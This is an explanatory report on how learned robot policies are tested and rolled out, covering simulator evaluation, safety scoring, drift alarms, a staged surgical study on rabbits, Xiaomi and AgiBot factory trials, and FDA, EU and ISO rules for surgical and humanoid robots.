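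Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator extends the surgical approach to nine types of robot. Nelson and colleagues tested it by replaying recorded actions and comparing about seven seconds of generated video with the real video, pixel by pixel. Its predictions were less accurate for tissue than for bench scenes. They did not measure whether it predicts a policy's success, so the correlations for the earlier single-robot model don't apply to it. Pixel error is also a weak guide to safety, because a clip on the wrong duct might change only a small part of the image. Most of its training data shows successful operations, which could give it the same optimistic bias.

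Developers can still use a world model to decide what to test on the robot. Nelson and colleagues used the single-robot model this way to choose between versions of GR00T-H.

Results may not even carry over between simulators. Kim trained GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO tasks, where it succeeded 97.65% of the time, but the same model failed all 68 industrial tests in another simulator. Kim attributes the failures to differences in images, physics and objects, and rules out a faulty setup because a hand-written controller passed every test. But that controller probably didn't use the camera images or the step that converts the model's outputs into movements, so an error in either could also have caused the failures.

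### Scoring safety apart from success

Many benchmarks check only where the objects are at the end of a run, so they miss any harm done earlier. Wan and colleagues describe SafeManip, which checks simulated runs against written rules about the order and timing of events and reports when each violation happened and how long it lasted. The checks use exact positions from the simulator, so a real robot would need sensors that supply the same information.

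ROBOGATE requires a policy to pass five tests, including at least 92% success, no collisions and drops in at most 3% of runs. Kim also combines the results into a score out of 100, but the separate tests are still needed. The trained GR00T model completed no tasks and still scored 49, mainly because it had no collisions. Two other models each scored 1, although one had 8 collisions in 68 runs and the other had 66. Even the model with no collisions could plausibly have a true collision rate of up to 4.3%.

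Other safety tests put a hazard in the scene. In the Veo study, a language model wrote vague requests, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle. The team ran policies on edited images of these scenes, found potentially unsafe behavior and reproduced some of it on the real robot. This is a good way to find hazards before anyone is near the arm, but the number found depends on which scenes the language model wrote, so it doesn't measure how often the robot would cause harm in use.

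### Watching for drift after release

A policy that passed every test can get worse as its equipment ages. During Nelson and colleagues' suturing tests, the surgical instruments wore down and the team replaced the wrist cameras with slightly different ones. ACT did worse than in its original published results. GR00T-H still completed 25% of its attempts, which the researchers take as a sign of resilience. But they have no result for GR00T-H with fresh instruments, so how much it declined, if at all, is unknown.

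Kim proposes tracking the success rate over the last 100 runs, with a warning if it falls by 5% and a critical alarm at 10%. That suits a packing robot, but it is too coarse to detect changes in rare failures. If the assembly robot's failure rate rose tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, fewer than 2% of 100-run windows would contain enough failures for a warning. An alarm triggered by three failures within 100 runs would usually catch the change within a few hundred runs. At the original failure rate, it would give a false alarm about once every 29,000 runs, or every 20 days if the robot did one run a minute around the clock.

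The failure rate can also rise when the policy and equipment stay the same. If the hospital in the earlier example began to see unusual ducts once in 200 operations instead of once in 1,000, the policy's failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.11%. In 2,000 operations, the hospital would expect about two failures instead of one or none, an increase that is hard to notice. It would also expect ten unusual ducts instead of two, a much clearer change that it could notice before anyone is injured. The hospital should therefore record the conditions of every operation and how often surgeons step in, as well as the outcomes.

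## Moving from tests to live use in hospitals and factories

Even careful testing leaves a robot's real failure rate uncertain, so developers usually release robots in stages and check the results before exposing more people to risk. Surgical teams test a robot in simulators, on dead tissue and on live animals before using it on a patient. Factories can put a robot to work on the real job much sooner because they can keep people out of its reach.

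### Recording a surgeon's own instruments

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) describes taking a surgical policy from its first recordings to appendectomies (removal of the appendix) on live rabbits. Most keyhole surgeons still hold their instruments by hand, and hospitals keep only the video, so the team attached a small sensor unit to the shaft of ordinary instruments.

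A keyhole instrument enters the body through a trocar, a tube in the abdominal wall. The shaft pivots where it passes through the tube, so it can only tilt, roll and slide in or out. A motion sensor measures the angles, a light sensor measures the distance to the trocar, and a magnetic sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open. A policy can learn from these readings even though no robot made the recorded movements.

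The sensors' readings had to be aligned in time. In the first version, depth readings arrived 325 milliseconds later than angle readings, mostly because the software smoothed the depth data. The policy outputs ten actions per second, so a recording could pair an angle with a depth from three actions earlier. The researchers had a robot arm move the instrument along a known path, measured each sensor's delay and shifted its readings to compensate. This cut the depth error during movement from 2.69 to 1.36 mm.

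### Choosing among 31 designs

The team recorded 533 demonstrations on two rabbit cadavers, then used them to train 31 versions of the policy. Each version controlled two robot arms in a simulator for 16 episodes of 15 seconds. If an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its pivot point, the episode ended and counted as a violation. In a patient, that could mean the instrument was tearing the abdominal wall or pressing hard on an organ.

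Counting violations alone would favor a policy that did nothing. GR00T-H, the surgical VLA described earlier, had violations in only 12% of episodes, but none of its 24 saved versions closed a jaw on tissue. The researchers therefore chose the design that most often lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws there without a violation.

In one set of five designs, the researchers varied only how much of the image encoder they retrained. The encoder is the part of the policy that interprets camera images, and it had already been trained on ordinary images. The researchers either left it unchanged or let surgical training adjust its last one to four blocks. Offline error is the average difference between the policy's actions and the surgeon's on recordings not used in training.

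| Blocks retrained | Violations | Full approach without a violation | Offline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% | 0.152 |
| 1 | 19% | 81% | 0.148 |
| 2 | 19% | 50% | 0.146 |
| 3 | 56% | 38% | 0.143 |
| 4 | 69% | 31% | 0.142 |

Offline error fell with every extra block, while the number of episodes with violations rose from 1 in 16 to 11 in 16. A team that chose by offline error would have picked the most dangerous of the five. Offline error doesn't capture how errors compound. Correcting the sensor delays raised the share of episodes with a successful lift from 19% to 81%, even though offline error got slightly worse.

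The winning design retrained one block and completed the approach in 13 of 16 episodes. That figure probably overstates its true success rate somewhat, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If all 31 designs had a true success rate of 50%, the chance of at least one scoring 13 or more would be about 28%. Several designs did much worse than 50%, so luck is a less likely explanation here, but 16 episodes are too few to show that this design is better than the runner-up, which succeeded in eight.

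The researchers then ran the winner on two real robot arms with a rabbit cadaver. In about 18 minutes of control, it had no violations, and the shaft stayed within 0.23 mm of its pivot point.

### Training on live animals

For the final policy, the team recorded a surgeon operating on four live, anesthetized rabbits. After removing faulty recordings, they had 849 demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes. In most of these, the surgeon rehearsed the cut by pressing the electrosurgical tool's pedal with the cutting current off. The surgeon made the real, irreversible cut through the appendix only once per animal, so the demonstrations contain at most four examples of it, fewer than of any other step.

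The researchers also tested whether the cadaver recordings could replace some of the live ones. They trained one policy from scratch and another that started from the cadaver-trained policy. The second policy's offline error was about 14% lower when both were trained on a quarter of the live demonstrations, and about 1% lower when both were trained on all of them. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue needs demonstrations on live tissue. Their evidence is limited because it relies on the same offline error that had proved misleading in the simulator, and they didn't try both policies on animals. The cadaver stage was still valuable because it let them reject 30 designs without testing any of them on an animal.

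Before the policy could be used on an animal, it had to pass several acceptance gates, which are limits the researchers set in advance. It had to detect every time the surgeon closed the jaws. It could wrongly fire the electric current at a rate of at most 5%, and its actual rate was 1.9%. It could fail to fire at a rate of at most 30%, and its actual rate was 3.2%. The looser limit on missed firing makes sense because a surgeon can repeat a missed burn but can't undo an unwanted one.

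Fixing the limits beforehand kept the team from adjusting them to suit the results. But the gates used only the last 5% of the recordings, about 42 demonstrations. These probably all came from the last rabbit, whose earlier demonstrations were in the training data. Passing the gates could therefore show that the policy had learned the task, but not that it would work on a new animal.

### Four new animals

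On one day, the team tried the policy on four other live rabbits. Each time, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed control to the policy and could take it back at any moment. Current could flow only if the policy requested it twice in a row, the jaws were closed and the operator had enabled it.

The policy completed the appendectomy in three of the four rabbits, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. It was in control for 34, 17 and 15 seconds. The shaft strayed by at most 0.84 mm, below the 5 mm at which the system would have stopped. All larger deviations that day occurred while a person was steering the arms. All four rabbits survived the following week with no visible abnormality.

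In the fourth animal, the left arm started in an awkward joint position. A program that enforces the arm's joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The researchers attribute this to the controller rather than the policy, but a hospital would still count it as a task failure because it would be buying the whole system. The failure caused no harm, and checking the arm's position before handover could probably prevent it. The team did compare six starting measurements with their ranges in the demonstrations. In two of the three successful cases, two of the six measurements were out of range. The policy still completed the task, but three animals are too few to show that it usually would.

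The surgeon also had to select each phase of the operation with a key, a job the researchers had planned to automate. The policy's input covers only the last fifth of a second, so it must also be given the current phase (approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting). A second model was meant to identify the phase from the video, but on the robot's endoscope its output matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random.

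In the simulator, the rate of full approaches had already fallen from 81% to 25% when a phase predictor trained on the demonstration videos replaced the correct phase. During the cadaver test, the predictor typically jumped to the final phase within 11 seconds. A different camera seems to have been enough to make the predictor fail, so a hospital that replaced its endoscope would need to test such a model again.

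### Levels of surgical autonomy

Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy. They cite a scale for medical robots that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
| 1 | Guides or limits a movement | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Carries out a chosen task | Chooses and starts the task |
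| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Selects or approves the plan |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

The rabbit study fits level 2, since the surgeon decided when each phase should begin. Each higher level transfers a judgment from the surgeon to the robot, and the training data must cover that judgment. For example, a level 2 robot that clipped a duct the surgeon had identified would mainly need demonstrations covering different angles, tissues and instrument positions. A level 4 robot that identified the duct itself would also need examples of the unusual anatomy that misleads surgeons. A developer can therefore start using a robot on patients with much less data by leaving the hardest judgment to the surgeon, as long as the surgeon makes that judgment instead of approving whatever the robot suggests.

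### Releasing a robot into a factory

A factory rollout usually starts with one narrow task. Engineers keep the type of part, its position and the lighting constant, and train the policy until it works reliably in those conditions. The robot then runs on the real line, inside a fence or under close supervision. If it needs help rarely enough, the supervisor can move farther away or oversee several robots. The company adds more stations, parts or robots only after that.

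Robots doing tightly controlled tasks may need little learning after release. Paxton's example in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* is a Sanctuary AI robot that inserts a plug. Robots working in more varied conditions may need a human supervisor for much longer. Paxton notes that Tesla had data from millions of miles of driving and still put drivers in its robotaxis, partly to collect their corrections.

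Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, has published results from several stages of such a release, though all its success rates are company claims. In March 2026, two of its humanoids loaded self-tapping nuts at its electric car plant. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) describes a supervised three-hour trial that the company called an internship. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Xiaomi named the line's pace and the share of good parts as the main obstacles to wider use.

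Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the success rate at the nut station rose from 90.2% to 98% by July, after about four months of work. It also reports a 90% success rate for each of two new jobs, sorting side covers for the center console and folding returnable boxes. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or how often people stepped in.

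Xiaomi says 98% is one percentage point below the rate for human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). If the two rates measure the same thing, the robot fails about twice as often as a person. Parolari (2026) points out in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* that the 98% applies to a single task and that the robots still need human help.

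In November, Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reported that a robot had worked an eight-hour shift at the cover-sorting station for the first time. Xiaomi said the robot met the day's production requirement and corrected its own errors, but the report gives no success rate. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) questions how autonomous the robots in Xiaomi's video of the shift were. If people guided them remotely for part of the time, the shift would be better evidence of the hardware's endurance than of how well the policy works.

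AgiBot, another Chinese robot maker, claims a higher success rate for its robots, which load tablet computers into test fixtures at a Longcheer factory. In a press release carried by AAP, the company reports a success rate of over 99.9% in continuous operation, with each operation taking 19–20 seconds and output reaching 310 tablets an hour. One robot working at that pace could complete only about 185 operations an hour, so the hourly output probably counts more than one robot or more than one tablet per operation. At 310 tablets an hour, a 99.9% success rate would mean about one failure every three hours.

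General-purpose models are less reliable without months of work on one job. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which describes a VLA trained on over 100,000 hours of real recordings, reports a 57.6% success rate on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated tasks, compared with the previous best of 46.6%. Simulated results don't translate directly to a factory, but a factory couldn't use a line on which about 42% of attempts failed.

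### Retries and remote help

A success rate doesn't show how much work a robot creates for people, because the robot may be able to try again when, for example, a nut doesn't go in. 辛 (2026) explains in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* that Xiaomi's robot senses the resistance, adjusts its posture and keeps probing until the part fits. Paxton considers a 98% success rate close to production quality for this task if the robot can handle retries.

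Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the robot can detect a failure and try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

With s at 90%, the chance of success is 99% within two independent attempts and 99.9% within three. But real attempts are rarely independent. If a third of the failures come from warped parts that will never fit, no number of retries can raise the success rate above about 96.7%. Retries also take time. Parolari reports that the robots follow a 76-second cycle, so a robot that needed 30 seconds per attempt could try only twice without delaying the line.

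When retries fail, a person has to help. Suppose every failure at the nut station takes a worker three minutes to fix while the robot waits. At a success rate of 90.2%, the robot would need help after about every 13 minutes of work and would be stopped for 19% of the time. At 98%, it would need help about once an hour and be stopped for less than 5% of the time. A worker who spent half of each shift helping robots could look after two robots in the first case and 11 in the second. The improvement from 90.2% to 98% could therefore change staffing needs more than it changes the number of good parts.

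A company that wants to show its robot is ready for wider use should publish the number of attempts, the success rates before and after retries, the number of interventions per hour and the share of time the robot was working. It should count remote help as an intervention, even if nobody walked to the station. Xiaomi's announcement and AgiBot's press release include only some of these figures, so it is hard to compare their robots with each other or with a conventional machine.

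A drop in interventions can also be misleading. It may happen because the policy improved, because the company gave the robot easier parts, or because supervisors stopped watching closely. To tell these causes apart, the team could keep some runs under full supervision at every stage and compare the number of problems found.

### How the two paths differ

The rabbit study and the factory trials both started with a narrow task and a person ready to take over. They differ mainly in how serious a mistake is and who decides whether to continue.

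| | Surgical robot | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Simulator, then cadavers | Empty cell with real parts |
| First live use | Anesthetized animals | Fenced or supervised station |
| Who or what can stop it | The surgeon, or limits in the controller | Workers with a stop button, or a door switch or light curtain |
| Cost of a retry | Seconds before the cut, but no retry is possible afterward | Usually seconds or a spoiled part |
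| Evidence for going further | Animal results, then patient trials | Success rate, interventions and speed on the line |
| Who gives permission | Ethics committees and regulators | Usually the company, within machinery law |

The cost of a mistake also affects how quickly a team can expand. Suppose a robot has completed n runs without a harmful failure, and the next stage will have g times as many runs. The failure rate could still be about 3/n, so the team could plausibly face up to

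(3/n) × gn = 3g

failures in that stage, however large n is. If the team makes each stage ten times as long as the faultless record before it, that is up to 30 failures. For the packing robot in the earlier examples, 30 failures would cost $150. For a robot that cuts ducts, they would be 30 injured patients.

If the surgical team instead increased its total number of operations by only 10% at a time, the limit would be about 0.3 injuries per step. Growing from 100 operations to 6,000 would then take 43 steps, with a review after each. If a supervising surgeon reliably caught nine errors in ten, each step could be about ten times as large for the same risk. The surgeon's actual detection rate is therefore one of the most useful things to measure early in a trial.

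Early failures in a factory are tolerable only while people are out of the robot's reach. When a company removes the fence so that a worker can share the station, a bad movement can cause a permanent injury, and the robot's record behind the fence provides little evidence about that risk. The team should treat removing the fence as a new release, even if the task and the policy are unchanged.

### Rules for surgical robots

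In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots as medical devices. A developer who wants to try a device that poses a significant risk on patients first needs the FDA's approval for the study, along with an ethics board's. To sell the device, the developer then needs one of three kinds of authorization:

- **510(k) clearance** is for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
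- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk.
- **Premarket approval** is for the highest-risk devices and usually requires clinical trials.

The da Vinci robots reached the market through 510(k) clearance, but a surgeon controls their instruments. A policy that cut tissue by itself would raise new safety questions, so it would probably need one of the other two routes.

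US law also partly addresses the problem that retraining restarts the test count. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can later make the listed changes without a new application. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol should explain how the developer will collect representative data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the model, and decide whether the new version passes.

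For example, a plan could let a developer add recordings from a new endoscope and retrain the phase predictor, provided that its predictions then matched surgeons' judgments in a fixed share of new operations. The plan can't give the device a new purpose, such as identifying a duct instead of clipping it. The developer doesn't have to submit another application, but still has to run the test operations needed to show that the retrained policy is safe.

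In the European Union, surgical robots come under medical device law, and those with high-risk AI will also come under the AI Act. The Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. Developers must test against measures and thresholds set beforehand, much as Yee and colleagues did with their gates, and must design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it.

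These requirements are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that it postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028. One reason was to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that will specify the requirements, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The details could still change because the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where another product law already contains equivalent ones, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

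Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance on change plans sets a minimum number of demonstrations or test runs. A developer has to choose those numbers and justify them, which makes the tolerable failure rate and the operating domain central to any application.

### Rules for factory robots

The EU's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from January 20, 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess any machine in which a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. Where appropriate, the technical file for an autonomous machine must also describe the system's capabilities and limits, the data used, and the development, testing and validation processes.

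The rule gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep learned policies out of safety functions. If a packing robot works behind a fence with an ordinary door switch, the switch provides the safety function, and the policy can change without affecting it. If a learned model determines when an arm must stop for a worker, the manufacturer is much more likely to need the outside assessment. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that was trained during development but does not change in use.

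The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Commission must instead write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, in time for them to apply from August 2, 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the change contentious and says it came late in the negotiations. A company that installs a robot trained with machine learning in 2027 will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation first and the added AI requirements about 18 months later. It would be sensible for the company to record the sources of the robot's training data and the gaps in it now, since both will be hard to reconstruct later.

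### Safety standards for humanoids

Laws state broad requirements, and technical standards explain how to meet them. No finished ISO standard yet covers humanoids in factories. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for personal-care robots doesn't apply to industry. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing.

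ISO lists the planned standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, an early version that national standards bodies review. It covers legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, in workplaces that the public can't freely enter. It excludes home robots, surgical robots, and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

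Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Novanta makes robot components and has a seat on the working group. On that schedule, the standard would appear around mid-2028, well after companies such as Xiaomi started putting humanoids on their production lines. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), a record from Serbia's standards institute, links the European version to the Machinery Regulation. If the EU formally recognizes the standard, manufacturers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. Until then, they have to make their own safety case, partly from standards for other machines.

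China has moved faster. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes China's HEIS 2026 as the only complete national standard written for humanoids. By its account, HEIS 2026 certifies the robot's intelligence, while North American practice certifies the workspace. Certifying a workspace suits a robot behind a fence, because engineers can show that the fence and switches work without knowing how often the policy fails. Certifying the robot could allow it to work in many places, but this depends on tests that predict how the policy will behave in untested conditions.

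Homes present the same difficulty, but they lack trained workers and safety fences. ISO is revising its 12-year-old standard for personal-care robots. The proposed revision covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee says the proposal neither sets limits nor suggests ways to test the robots.
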